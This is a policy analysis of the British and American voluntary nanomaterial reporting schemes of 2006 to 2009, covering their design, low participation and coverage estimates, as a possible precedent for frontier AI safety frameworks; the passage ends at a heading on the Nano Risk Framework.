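# Voluntary nanomaterial safety schemes as a precedent for AI safety frameworks

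## Nanomaterials, their uncertain hazards, and the comparison with AI

Under voluntary nanomaterial safety schemes, companies could tell a government what they knew about very small-scale materials, test those materials, or follow agreed rules for handling them, but no law required them to. Most of the schemes date from 2006 to 2009. The British and American governments each ran one, and companies and trade bodies wrote codes of conduct. The materials were on sale before anyone knew how dangerous they were, and officials wanted data before they wrote rules.

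Developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems have since done something similar. They publish policies, which began as voluntary commitments, on how they will test their systems for dangerous capabilities and respond to the results, while researchers are still working out how to run such tests. This similarity makes the nanomaterial schemes a possible precedent. How good a precedent they are depends partly on what the materials were and what nobody knew about them.

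### What an engineered nanomaterial is

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size, though the schemes differed on the exact limits. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), an early and influential review by the UK's national academies of science and engineering, sorts the materials by how many of their dimensions are nanoscale. A thin surface coating is nanoscale in one dimension, nanowires and nanotubes in two, and nanoparticles in all three. The academies preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because tiny size was the only feature they could find that the various activities shared. A regulator who asks companies about nanomaterials may therefore get answers about substances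 with no chemistry in common.

The word "deliberately" also matters because nanoscale matter has long existed. The UK Government (2009), in its reply to an official inquiry into the subject, named volcanic eruptions and the bubbles in beer as sources. But manufacturers had gained more control over structure at this scale and were using that control in more products.

Sunscreen was a familiar use of nanomaterials in the 2000s. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment common in paint, blocks ultraviolet light but ordinarily leaves a white film on the skin. Small enough particles scatter much less visible light, so the film turns transparent but still blocks ultraviolet. Silver kills microbes, and nanosilver does so at low doses, which made it attractive for cleaning products, clothing and wound dressings. An inventory at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, listed 235 nanosilver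 products on sale worldwide by 2009, although the UK Government thought that few had reached British shops beyond some food supplements and cleaning products. Carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into cylinders, went into plastics for light, stiff goods such as tennis rackets and bicycle frames.

The same substance can behave differently at this scale mainly because smaller particles have more surface area for the same mass. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/*d*, so particles with a thousandth of the diameter have a thousand times more surface area per gram. A gram of silver has about 0.06 square metres of surface in particles 10 micrometres across and about 57 square metres in particles 10 nanometres across. Solids react with their surroundings at the surface, so the finer powder can react, dissolve or release ions far faster. In the smallest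 particles, the confinement of electrons also alters optical and electrical properties.

This is a problem for safety rules, which mostly count chemicals by weight. When the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) advised ministers on the planned British reporting scheme, they suggested that any production threshold for inclusion be lower than the one for normal chemical testing, because scientists suspected that toxicity increased with surface area. A tonnage limit that made sense for a coarse powder could exempt a quantity of nanoparticles with far more reactive surface.

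### Hazard, exposure and risk

The terms hazard, exposure and risk often recur in disputes about nanomaterials, and people outside toxicology often use them as synonyms. Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, exposure is contact with the hazardous substance, and risk combines the two. A mildly irritating substance in a daily face cream may therefore pose more risk than a highly toxic one sealed in a steel drum.

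Nanotubes in a tennis racket illustrate the distinction. The academies expected little exposure from such composites, since nanotubes make up a small fraction of the product and must stay fixed in place for it to work. They still wanted this assumption tested at every stage from production to disposal. A finished racket may shed nothing, but a worker sanding one or a plant shredding old ones may release dust. The methods for fixing nanotubes in place were often trade secrets, so manufacturers were best placed to do the testing, and the academies wanted them to share their findings with regulators.

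Quantifying a risk requires measures of hazard and exposure. Around 2008, assessors had neither for most engineered nanomaterials.

### Why nobody could assess the risk around 2008

In 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the British government, published *Novel Materials in the Environment: The Case of Nanotechnology*, a report on the properties of nanomaterials and the pathways by which they might reach people and ecosystems. The commission found no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed anyone. The government agreed, but accepted that harm was possible. The finding offers limited reassurance because the means of detecting harm barely existed.

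The standard toxicity tests might not apply to nanomaterials. They were developed for conventional chemicals and typically describe a dose as a mass of substance in a volume of water or food. Nanoparticles can clump together, settle to the bottom of the tank or pick up a coating from the surrounding liquid, so the dose an organism receives may differ from the one the experimenter measured out. Between 2006 and early 2009, the Environmental Nanoscience Initiative, a British research programme, funded 17 small projects, some of them on toxicity in freshwater and marine organisms. The UK Government concluded from them that the existing test guidelines needed review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which richer countries agree on chemical test methods, then took on that review.

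Exposure was also hard to measure. The Royal Commission wanted the environment agencies to monitor manufactured nanoparticles in the environment. Ministers accepted the idea where a specific risk had been identified, but conceded that the tools did not exist. Part of the difficulty is that air, water and soil already contain vast numbers of nanoparticles from natural sources, engines and fires, and a particle counter alone cannot distinguish these from manufactured ones. By 2009 the National Physical Laboratory, which keeps Britain's measurement standards, had set up what the government described as the world's first accredited calibration service for counts of airborne nanoparticles, but distinguishing manufactured particles from the background was still a research problem.

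The number of cases was another difficulty. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had asked the government to collect data on particle size and shape, noting that the ratio of length to width probably affects whether the body can clear a particle. They also asked about encapsulation, because a coating is likely to change how a particle reacts and whether it clumps. The surrounding medium matters for similar reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that one substance comes in five sizes, four shapes and five coatings, and that people or wildlife may meet it in air, fresh water or blood. That gives 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 cases. If the same were true of each of the 14 nanomaterials then on the OECD's priority list, the total would be 4,200.

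Nobody proposed testing all 300 cases in such a grid. Many would probably behave like their neighbours, and a toxicologist who knew which variable caused the harm could test a few and infer the rest. But toxicologists did not yet know which variable that was. The academies said in 2006 that it was still unclear what information was needed to determine the risks. This gap bears most directly on voluntary reporting, because a government that does not know which properties matter cannot be sure it is asking companies to report the right ones.

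Research to close the gap came late. The academies had called for a directed research programme, in which a government commissions research to settle particular questions. Almost two years later, in June 2006, they complained that there still wasn't one. Funding did follow. The Medical Research Council had awarded £3 million for nanotoxicology since 2007, and the second phase of the Environmental Nanoscience Initiative, a joint venture with the United States, had over £6 million. A national centre for nanotoxicology was to start work only in late 2009, a year after the British reporting scheme had closed.

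Existing law did not close this gap. The UK Government pointed out that cosmetics, biocides, medicines and foods were already covered by safety rules, though none specific to nanomaterials, and that suppliers had a general duty to sell only safe consumer goods. But a supplier can be confident of meeting that duty only if an accepted test would reveal the danger.

### The Edinburgh study of nanotubes in mice

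The best-known evidence about hazards from the period concerns carbon nanotubes. Some are long, thin, stiff and durable, like asbestos fibres, which cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after exposure. The academies had singled out nanotubes for attention in 2004 because of this resemblance, and in 2008 a team led from the University of Edinburgh tested it directly.

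The researchers injected 50 micrograms of multiwalled nanotubes, which consist of several nested cylinders, into the abdominal cavity of each mouse. The cavity served as a stand-in for the chest because both have the same kind of lining, called the mesothelium. Within a week, the long nanotubes, but not the short ones, had caused inflammation and granulomas, which are small knots of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove. The reaction thus depended on length, as it does with asbestos, and the researchers urged great caution before companies put such products on the market.

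The experiment was a pilot. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, a commentary that compares it with other injection studies of the time, notes that the team did not evaluate whether the inflammation would persist and turn into mesothelioma. Injection also skips the steps that would have to occur before a worker was harmed. The nanotubes would have to get into the air, the worker would have to breathe them in, and enough long ones would have to travel from the lung to its outer lining and stay there. The experiment gives no estimate of how often any of that happens. The UK Government said the experiment had proved that nanotubes and asbestos share one step in the causal chain for mesothelioma, but not that nanotubes would have the effects of asbestos.

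Other laboratories got results that looked contradictory. According to *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, one team did find mesothelioma in mice, but at 3 milligrams per animal, sixty times the Edinburgh dose, and in a strain with only one working copy of a gene that suppresses tumours. Another found it in rats 40 weeks after a single injection of 240 micrograms. A third group gave rats between 2 and 20 milligrams, waited two years and found none, but their nanotubes were less than a micrometre long, and the Edinburgh result suggests that such short tubes would have little effect. The results may therefore not conflict, because the experiments used different species, doses and lengths of tube. Somebody who read only the two-year rat study could have concluded that nanotubes were harmless.

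The suspicion has since grown stronger. *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma*, a review of animal models of the disease, cites an experiment in which multiwalled nanotubes, delivered through the windpipe, caused mesothelioma in 16% of rats. In 2009 officials had to act on much less evidence. Advisers at Cambridge University told the environment department that current uses of nanotubes were unlikely to present a serious risk to the public, though they wanted further study. The department commissioned research on exposure over the life of the products. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, told employers to keep a high level of control. The two pieces of advice are compatible because a worker who handles loose powder and a shopper who buys a racket have very different exposure to the same hazard.

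### Reporting schemes, testing programmes and codes

Governments and companies tried several voluntary instruments in these circumstances, and it is easy to run them together.

In a government reporting scheme, officials ask companies to hand over what they already know. Two examples are the UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, which the environment department (Defra) ran from September 2006 to September 2008, and the Basic part of the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in January 2008. Companies may hesitate to give a regulator data that would help a competitor, and such schemes usually let them supply it as confidential business information, which the regulator agrees not to publish.

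The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering thought the British scheme was a reasonable way to learn quickly what manufacturers were making, provided that they contributed, but doubted that it could do much more. They also worried that volunteers might not be typical, so the data would misrepresent the materials in use. One form of this problem is adverse selection, in which companies with the least to hide come forward while others stay away. The two academies urged Defra to make reporting compulsory without delay if participation was poor. If companies believe that ministers will follow such advice, it creates a regulatory threat, which is the prospect that a legal duty will follow the failure of a voluntary scheme.

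A testing programme demands more of companies because they agree to produce data that do not yet exist. They must pay for laboratory work and accept that the results may be unwelcome. The In-Depth part of the American programme was meant to work this way. Governments can also pool testing among themselves, as OECD members did for the 14 priority materials.

An industry code is a set of principles or procedures for handling nanomaterials that a company or association adopts without being legally required to. It may cover ventilation, protective clothing, waste or the assessment of new products. A code can protect workers well without giving the regulator any information, because it need not require the company to send data to anyone. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company follows its code unless the company submits to an independent check, such as the accreditation that AssuredNano,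 a British company, offered to nanomaterial producers.

A poor result is therefore hard to interpret. If a reporting scheme brings in little hazard data, companies may have withheld their data or had none to give. If no one volunteers for a testing programme, the reason may be the expense or doubts about whether the available tests would produce much useful information. The number of signatories to a code is very weak evidence of how they behave.

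### AI safety frameworks and capability thresholds

An AI safety framework is a frontier AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The dangerous capabilities typically include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. For each one, the company describes a capability threshold, the level at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the system, filters that block dangerous requests, or a delayed release. The company runs the tests, judges whether the system has reached the threshold, and is supposed to strengthen the safeguards if it has.

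The science behind that judgement is also unsettled. A system that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the instructions and software tools that would bring it out. Even when a system passes, the meaning of its score outside the laboratory is uncertain, since a system that answers difficult questions about viruses may or may not enable a novice to produce one. Results can also change with the wording of the task, the time allowed and any further training, so AI evaluators also face many combinations of these conditions. A dangerous capability resembles what toxicologists call a hazard, and access to the system resembles exposure. None of the nanomaterial documents discusses AI, so these parallels are an inference from the structure of the two problems.

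The comparison is also imperfect. AI testers do not have to wait two years for rats to develop tumours, and can often repeat an experiment within days. But AI developers replace their systems so often that a careful result can be out of date soon after it is published, whereas a nanotube made to the 2008 recipe is the same today. AI safety frameworks also do not match any single type of nanomaterial scheme. They are closest to industry codes because companies write them, but they include a promise to generate new evidence, which in the nanomaterial field was the role of testing programmes. The government reporting schemes, which left the clearest numerical record, are less similar in this respect.

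Few companies took part in the voluntary nanomaterial schemes, and little of the information they submitted concerned hazard. Observers have blamed weak incentives, the lack of a legal duty and the immaturity of the science. Each of these could be present in AI to a different degree, or absent, so it is unclear what weak participation in the nanomaterial schemes implies for AI safety frameworks.

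## What the UK and US schemes asked for and what they received

The British scheme came first. On 31 March 2006 the environment department, Defra, published a proposal for it and sent the document to more than 120 organisations. The consultation drew 37 replies over twelve weeks (Defra 2006). Industry and trade associations sent 15, civil society groups eight, academics six and a mixed group the other eight.

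Defra wanted enough information to consider the hazard, exposure and risk of different nanomaterials, and it planned to compare company data with the results of publicly funded research. Most respondents supported the plan, though the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering did so on condition that it did not delay that research. Civil society groups generally objected because they thought Defra would do little about environmental risks while it gathered evidence. They wanted to keep free nanomaterials out of the environment until the danger could be assessed. Several respondents asked for compulsory reporting from the start, but Defra refused because it thought there was too little evidence to justify a legal duty.

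Some replies were good forecasts. Many respondents said success depended on industry taking part fully. Many also warned that companies were very unlikely to hand over data that could hurt them competitively if it became public. One respondent thought the long data request might put companies off, and suggested a core list of data and a longer list of desirable data. One reason respondents gave for opposing a minimum production volume was that the government was unlikely to be overwhelmed with data.

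### What Defra asked companies to report

Defra limited the scheme to "free" engineered nanomaterials with two or more dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. A material was free if it was not in a fixed matrix, and Defra did not count a liquid as one. Nanotubes in a sports racket were therefore outside the scheme, although Defra wanted to hear about materials that could come loose at some point in a product's life. A thin film was also outside, because only its thickness is nanoscale.

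The choice of 200 nanometres was a compromise. One respondent had wanted the usual limit of 100, another had proposed 200, and a third opposed any limit because new effects can occur in particles of up to 1,000 nanometres. Defra accepted that size alone does not determine how a material behaves, but it wanted a clear rule. It said it would also welcome data on larger materials if the data helped to show a potential risk.

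The two academies had suggested a lower production threshold than the one for ordinary chemicals, but Defra set no minimum quantity at all. It also invited universities, research organisations and firms that handle nanomaterial waste to take part, as well as manufacturers, importers and commercial users.

Defra acknowledged that its data form was long. It described the list of data as "indicative", in capital letters, and said that it would welcome an entry in any field and did not expect anyone to complete them all. Participants could submit their data electronically, by post or in person, and could reuse forms they had prepared for other governments. Defra asked them to describe their test methods and to indicate where they had data they did not want to disclose. It promised not to request new animal tests.

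This flexibility made it easier to take part, but it also made the number of submissions a poor measure of what Defra learned. A name and a particle size counted as one submission, and so did a full set of toxicity studies. Blank fields were also ambiguous unless the company explained them.

Defra said that it would keep all data confidential unless the owner expressly allowed otherwise. If someone requested the data under freedom of information law, Defra would consult the company that had supplied them, but it did not guarantee that they would stay secret. Companies could also report through a third party such as a trade association. Defra would publish quarterly updates in general terms, which let outsiders follow the number of submissions but not judge their content.

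The scheme was to run for two years with a review every six months. Several respondents saw little point in spending more than a few months on data that already existed, while others wanted up to five years. Defra kept to two years because companies might add to their first submission as knowledge grew. It also decided against a pilot with a few companies because it thought this would only delay data collection.

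### Thirteen responses in the UK

Defra launched the scheme on 22 September 2006, the same day Nanowerk published *UK launches reporting scheme to address nanotechnology uncertainties* (2006). Lord Rooker, the minister responsible, called wide participation critical, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. Some scientists were optimistic. Gabriel Aeppli, director of the London Centre for Nanotechnology, said in Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA’s nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme* that, so far, paperwork should not deter British innovation, since the scheme was voluntary and had no rigid format.

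Lynn Bergeson, an American lawyer who works on chemical regulation, summarised most of Defra's quarterly reports as they came out. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that Defra had received six submissions by 3 April 2007, four from industry and two from academia. Companies had told officials that they were unsure what the scheme covered and were concerned about resources and confidentiality. Defra still believed that a number of further submissions were on their way.

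Three submissions arrived over the next few months, all from industry, and the total then stayed at nine. Defra reported no new submissions in autumn 2007 (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*) and none in the next two quarterly reports.

In late July 2007 the Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances, a group of experts that advises the government on chemicals, reported on its review of the scheme. It concluded that Defra needed better guidance documents to attract more participants and to get more relevant, higher-quality data from them. The committee wanted Defra to explain the scheme's purpose more clearly and to say more explicitly which data it wanted from industry. Defra had issued a long form and welcomed partial responses, so a company that wanted to help could not easily tell which entries mattered.

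The remedy was slow. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reported that Defra was still updating the guidance in December 2007. It aimed to publish the new version in early February 2008, with a letter restating the importance of the scheme. By then some 16 of the 24 months would have passed. The total was still nine when Defra posted its next report on 19 May 2008. According to Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, Defra and the Technology Strategy Board, a public body that funds innovation, were also paying for a telephone survey between May and August. Callers would ask selected companies and researchers about their work with nanotechnologies and offer help with a submission, by telephone or on site.

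The total rose to eleven in the seventh quarterly report, nine from industry and two from academia, according to CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009), a blog post from a library on professional ethics. The telephone calls or the revised guidance may have contributed to the two additional submissions, but the timing alone doesn't show whether they did. According to the same post, Defra had not yet released a final review in January 2009, about four months after the scheme closed. In June 2009 the UK Government put the number of responses at 13, the highest figure in any of these accounts.

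The 13 responses are hard to convert into a participation rate. The consultation list of 120 can't serve as the denominator because it covered a wide range of interested parties, not only firms that handled nanomaterials. The replies to the consultation are a better comparison. In 2006, 15 companies and trade associations sent opinions, and fewer industrial bodies than that had sent data by the seventh quarterly report. However, sending an opinion takes much less work than sending data, and a trade association may have opinions to send even if it doesn't make anything.

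The British government later claimed more from the data than one would expect from so few submissions. In the OECD's *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011), a review in which eight countries described nine such surveys, British officials said they had obtained enough information to conclude that nanoscale cerium oxide posed no threat to health or the environment. They also said that data on carbon nanotubes had allowed a targeted response to the risk. If so, even a handful of good submissions was useful. But the claim about cerium oxide needs some caution. In 2009, nine months after the scheme had ended, the government was jointly sponsoring a £3.7 million project to study the characteristics and likely ecological impact of cerium oxide and zinc oxide, so it evidently still considered the question open. The conclusion it reported to the OECD may rest partly on that later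 work.

In 2009 ministers were considering a revised scheme, closer to a simple checklist, that could cover who made or imported nanomaterials, in what quantities and for which uses. They preferred to leave open whether it would be voluntary, and said they would reconsider making it compulsory if industry did not respond to a voluntary version.

### The American program and its four tests of success

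The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took longer to prepare. It held its first public meeting on a voluntary program in June 2005 and launched the Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008, sixteen months after the British launch. In between, it consulted an advisory committee, held two scientific meetings and published draft plans for public comment.

The National Pollution Prevention and Toxics Advisory Committee, which advised EPA on chemicals policy, proposed in November 2005 how to judge such a program. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), the committee thought that success would depend on four things:

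- the rate of participation;
- the amount and quality of the information that participants generated;
- the adequacy and potential effectiveness of existing practices for managing risk;
- the lessons that EPA could draw, for example about which characteristics of a material matter to its risk, and whether the rules needed to change.

EPA's account of these tests gives no figure for the participation rate that would count as success or the amount of hazard data that would be enough. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), the official notice announcing the final design, still invited suggestions for criteria by which to evaluate the program. EPA therefore had a good deal of freedom in judging the results.

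The program ran alongside the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. The Act requires companies to notify EPA before they make or import a chemical that is not on an official inventory. EPA decides whether a chemical is new by its molecular identity and ignores particle size, so nanoscale titanium dioxide counted as an existing chemical and required no notice. Carbon nanotubes counted as new because EPA treated them as distinct from graphite and the other forms of carbon on the inventory. Some manufacturers found this confusing, and EPA published a clarification in October 2008. EPA therefore knew least about nanomaterials that counted as existing chemicals, and the voluntary program was supposed to help fill that gap.

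### The Basic and In-Depth programs

Under the Basic Program, EPA asked companies that made, imported, processed or used nanomaterials to send whatever they knew or could reasonably find out about them, including their physical and chemical properties, hazards, uses, potential exposures and the precautions the company took. Researchers could also take part. EPA gave definitions and examples but set no firm boundary on which materials qualified.

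EPA offered an optional form, adapted from the one for new chemicals, and asked companies to submit a separate form for each material or explain any grouping. The blank form was 16 pages long, but companies could send data in any format, according to EPA's web page for the program, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*. Like Defra, EPA told companies that they did not have to complete the whole form.

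The US scheme set an early target date because commenters had warned that participants in voluntary initiatives often wait until the last stages to submit anything. EPA asked for Basic data within six months, by 28 July 2008, and said it would take the response into account when deciding whether to use its legal powers to collect information. It continued to accept data after that date.

In the In-Depth Program, a company or group of companies would sponsor new data on a representative material. EPA and the sponsor would review the existing data, identify the gaps, and then agree on a plan. The plan could include laboratory tests for health and environmental hazards, exposure measurements, studies of how the material moved through the environment, or checks on whether ventilation and protective equipment worked. EPA intended to begin coordinating meetings 90 days after the launch.

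American agencies have to estimate how much work an information request will cause. For its estimate, EPA assumed 240 responses to the Basic Program at an average of 154.3 hours each, or nearly four weeks of full-time work for one person. For the In-Depth Program it assumed 15 responses at 2,500 hours each, more than a year of one person's work. These were planning figures, not targets, but they give some idea of the scale that officials had in mind.

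EPA handled confidential business information under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company marked what it wanted to protect and supplied a version without those details, which EPA published on its website. Other federal agencies with the necessary clearance could see the confidential data, but foreign governments needed the company's permission. The British default was nearly the reverse, with everything staying confidential unless the owner agreed to release it.

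Participants received public acknowledgement on EPA's website and possibly some feedback on their data, but no legal relief. Commenters had asked EPA to let participants who discovered they had missed a new-chemical notice file it late without penalty, and to exempt participants from future reporting rules. EPA refused both requests.

The agency then publicised the program by contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations through letters, telephone calls and meetings, and by presenting at over 30 regional, national and international events.

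### What EPA received

Participation grew steadily through 2008, though from a low base.

| Date in 2008 | Companies and associations | Nanomaterials | Chemicals | In-Depth commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July (target date) | 16 | 91 | 47 | 1 |
| 1 September | 21 | 106 | 52 | not given |
| 23 October | 25 | more than 113 | not given | 3 |
| 8 December | 29 | 123 | 58 | 4 |

Another seven companies had promised Basic submissions by December but not yet sent them. Thirteen of the 29 participants had missed the July target, so the commenters who expected companies to delay were at least partly right. Even if EPA had approached all 29, fewer than one in five of the organisations it approached took part. EPA had asked for one form per material, so its estimate of 240 Basic responses is best compared with the 123 materials, about half as many. There were four In-Depth commitments, compared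 with an assumed 15.

The total of 123 materials also depends heavily on one participant. Strem Chemicals, a specialty chemicals supplier, accounts for about 64 of them in the list of participants that EPA attached to its interim report. Many are variants of the same metal, such as gold particles with different shapes or coatings. The other 28 participants reported about two materials each on average.

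EPA found that companies made a large share of the 123 materials only for research and development. It considered information on them useful because a laboratory material may later become a commercial one, but the total overstated what EPA had learned about products in use.

Some of the submissions were long. EPA's web page *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* links to a 150-page submission from the chemical company Arkema, a 52-page risk assessment worksheet from DuPont for a light stabiliser, and seven files of 16 to 78 pages from BASF. The two shortest BASF files are as long as the blank form. Length is a crude guide to content, however, because a file can describe manufacture and use over many pages without reporting any toxicity tests.

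EPA reported that most submissions covered physical and chemical properties, commercial uses, basic manufacturing processes and risk management. Very few included studies of toxicity or fate (where a substance goes in the environment and what becomes of it). EPA therefore learned far more from the Basic Program about what companies were making than about whether it was dangerous. It put off assessing how complete or useful the data were until its final report.

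Confidentiality further limited what outsiders could learn. Sixteen entries in the December list replace the material's name with a note that it is confidential business information. Dow Chemical reported three materials and named none of them. Two participants also kept their own names secret.

The four companies that committed to the In-Depth Program were SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. All of them proposed carbon materials, mostly nanotubes. None of the large chemical companies in the Basic Program, such as BASF, Dow or DuPont, had joined them, although the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, had expressed interest in a research program with EPA. Because nanotubes counted as new chemicals, EPA could in some cases require tests on them anyway, so the commitments may have added less than they appeared to. In January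 2009, a year after the launch, no testing had begun, and EPA was still planning to start discussions with the four companies about which tests to run.

### How EPA estimated what it had missed

The American record is more informative than the British one because EPA tried to estimate how much of the market its participants represented, which a count of participants does not show. The agency got two different results, depending on what it counted.

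EPA distinguished a chemical, which has one molecular identity, from a nanomaterial, which is a particular physical form of that chemical. For example, titanium dioxide with a particular crystal structure is one chemical, but its 10-nanometre and 20-nanometre forms are two nanomaterials.

No complete register of nanomaterials existed, so EPA built a baseline from two outside sources. One was a database run by Nanowerk, a nanotechnology website that catalogues materials for sale. It held 2,084 potential nanomaterials in July 2008. EPA removed those outside the program's interest and those that counted as new chemicals, including carbon nanotubes, and grouped duplicate entries. This left 1,332 entries for 199 existing chemicals. EPA assumed that a chemical was commercially significant if the database listed at least five commercial product forms of it, because materials with only one or a few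 forms often seemed to be made to order or available only for research. About 55 chemicals met this threshold.

The other source was the Woodrow Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products, which listed 606 products in February 2008. EPA could at least partly identify the nanomaterial in 467 of them, sometimes by an educated guess. For this source, EPA considered a chemical commercially relevant if it appeared in even one product, and it arrived at 48 chemicals.

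EPA compared these sources with the submissions it had received by 1 September. They covered 52 chemicals, of which 34 were existing ones and 18 were new or probably new. After it merged all three sets and removed overlaps, EPA had 91 existing chemicals that were probably in commercial use at the nanoscale. Participants had reported 28 of them in some form:

28 ÷ 91 ≈ 31% reported, and 63 ÷ 91 ≈ 69% unreported.

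The unreported share was 69%, slightly more than two-thirds, though EPA described it as "nearly two-thirds". The gap is wider if only commercial production counts. Submissions indicated commercial production for only 15 of the 28 chemicals, or about 16% of the 91, and the other 13 appeared only as research materials.

EPA concluded that the scheme had received no reports on about 90% of the individual nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), a press release from an American campaign group, described the same gap as submissions on less than 10% of more than 1,000 materials. The 90% figure is higher than the 69% largely because it counts individual materials instead of chemicals. If one company reports one kind of nanoscale zinc oxide, the chemical counts as covered, even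 if a dozen other sizes and coatings in suppliers' catalogues remain unreported. Which figure matters more depends on how far different forms of a chemical share the same hazards, which was still an open question.

### How far to trust the estimate

EPA acknowledged that the denominators of both percentages were weak. Nanowerk did not separate research materials from commercial ones, regularly check whether listed materials were still available, or verify suppliers' descriptions. The Wilson Center relied on manufacturers' claims, and a company may advertise "nano" ingredients that its product does not contain. Both sources included goods not covered by the Toxic Substances Control Act, such as cosmetics and pesticides. EPA also kept foreign suppliers in the comparison because it assumed Americans could import their materials. All of these choices could inflate the denominators and make the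 program look worse than it was.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. Nanowerk omitted whole classes of material, such as nanoclays. The Wilson Center was unlikely to list products whose makers did not advertise their nanomaterials, and these may be the products a regulator most wants to find. EPA also suspected that some participants had not reported everything they made.

The program's share depends heavily on the threshold of five product forms, which EPA chose for the interim report while asking for comments on the method. Without a commercial threshold, the program had 34 of the 234 existing chemicals in the three sources combined, or about 15%. With the threshold, its share doubles to 31%. A higher threshold would have changed the figure again, and the data provide no basis for choosing a particular number of forms.

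It is reasonable to believe that most commercial nanoscale chemicals were missing from the program, although it would be a mistake to treat the 69% or 90% figure as a measurement. The 28 reported chemicals would make up half of the commercial total only if that total were 56, which would mean EPA was wrong about 35 of the 63 chemicals it listed as unreported. Participants reported six more chemicals between September and December, but even if all six had been on that list, the reported share would have risen only to 34 of 91, or 37%.

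### EPA's verdict on its own program

EPA concluded in January 2009 that the program "can be considered successful". It argued that participants had supplied a considerable amount of valuable data that it could not otherwise have obtained in less than a year, particularly on uses, material properties and companies' precautions. It said the submissions had also helped it identify several companies that needed to file, or at least inquire about, legal notices for nanotubes and related carbon molecules. Participants had reported 12 of the 14 materials on the OECD's priority list for testing, and four companies had committed to support further tests.

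EPA probably did learn about uses and precautions faster than it would have without the program, since it had no routine source of such information for existing chemicals. The coverage of 12 priority materials is less impressive, because a single submission of any kind counted as coverage. EPA also listed the four testing commitments among its reservations, writing that the low rate of engagement suggested that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

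EPA also noted that two-thirds of chemicals and 90% of materials were missing from the submissions, and that some submissions left out details of manufacture and use. A number lacked data on exposure or hazard, two of the main categories EPA had said it needed to assess risk. It said it would consider how to use its legal powers to fill the gaps.

Judged by the advisory committee's four tests, the program did less well than EPA's headline suggested. EPA said it needed higher participation and, where applicable, more information from participants. Many companies had described their precautions, but EPA still needed to understand whether these were adequate. In later answers to the OECD, American officials reported more bluntly that companies were developing risk management measures based on little or no data. The program did best on the fourth test, because EPA had learned something about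 how to structure a reporting request and where voluntary reporting fell short. These lessons were useful, but an agency can learn them from a program that fails the other three tests.

The verdict and the December 2008 figures were also interim, because the program had another year to run. EPA promised a fuller evaluation for early 2010, including the missing analysis of how useful and complete the submissions were.

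### The two schemes side by side

The raw numbers do not show that the American program did better, because Defra counted submissions while EPA counted companies and materials separately. The American market was also much larger, and Defra had asked only for existing data, so the British scheme had no counterpart to the In-Depth Program. Both governments consulted widely before they began, and American officials still told the OECD that public consultation leads to good participation. The British officials recommended simple forms, good guidance and more publicity for the benefits to industry. The Americans thought one year would have been long enough.

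Low response rates were common elsewhere too. Six of the countries in the OECD review described their response rate as low (under 40%) or very low (under 20%). Five of the six said they had nonetheless obtained valuable information.

| | UK Voluntary Reporting Scheme | US Stewardship Program |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2006 to September 2008 | January 2008, with a planned end in January 2010 |
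| Request | Existing data | Basic: existing data. In-Depth: new data, including tests |
| Scope | Free materials with two or more dimensions up to 200 nanometres | Definitions and examples, but no firm boundary |
| Form | Long standard form, with any entry welcome | Optional 16-page form, with any format welcome |
| Time to respond | Two years | Six-month target for Basic data, with later submissions welcome |
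| Confidentiality | Everything confidential unless the owner agreed to release it | Companies marked confidential data, and EPA published the rest |
| Latest count | 13 responses (June 2009) | 29 companies and associations, 123 materials (December 2008) |
| Commitments to new tests | Not requested | Four companies, with no test plan by January 2009 |
| Hazard information | Officials later cited useful data on cerium oxide and carbon nanotubes | Very few studies of toxicity or fate |
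| Estimated coverage | No comparable estimate | 28 of 91 commercially relevant existing chemicals; about 10% of commercial nanomaterials |
| Official evaluation | Advisory committee review in July 2007 | Interim report in January 2009, with a final report due in early 2010 |

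## What industry codes for nanomaterials required and who followed them

Companies, investors, campaigners and public bodies were writing codes on how to handle nanomaterials while Defra and EPA were asking companies for data. Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini (2010) compared the main codes in *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices*, written for an EU-funded project with partners in ten countries. The project existed to promote the European Commission's own code, so its members had good reason to look for signs that companies and governments were using codes, but they found few.

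Some of the codes are little more than a page of principles. The most detailed is a procedure for deciding whether to continue developing a product.

### The Nano Risk Framework, step by step

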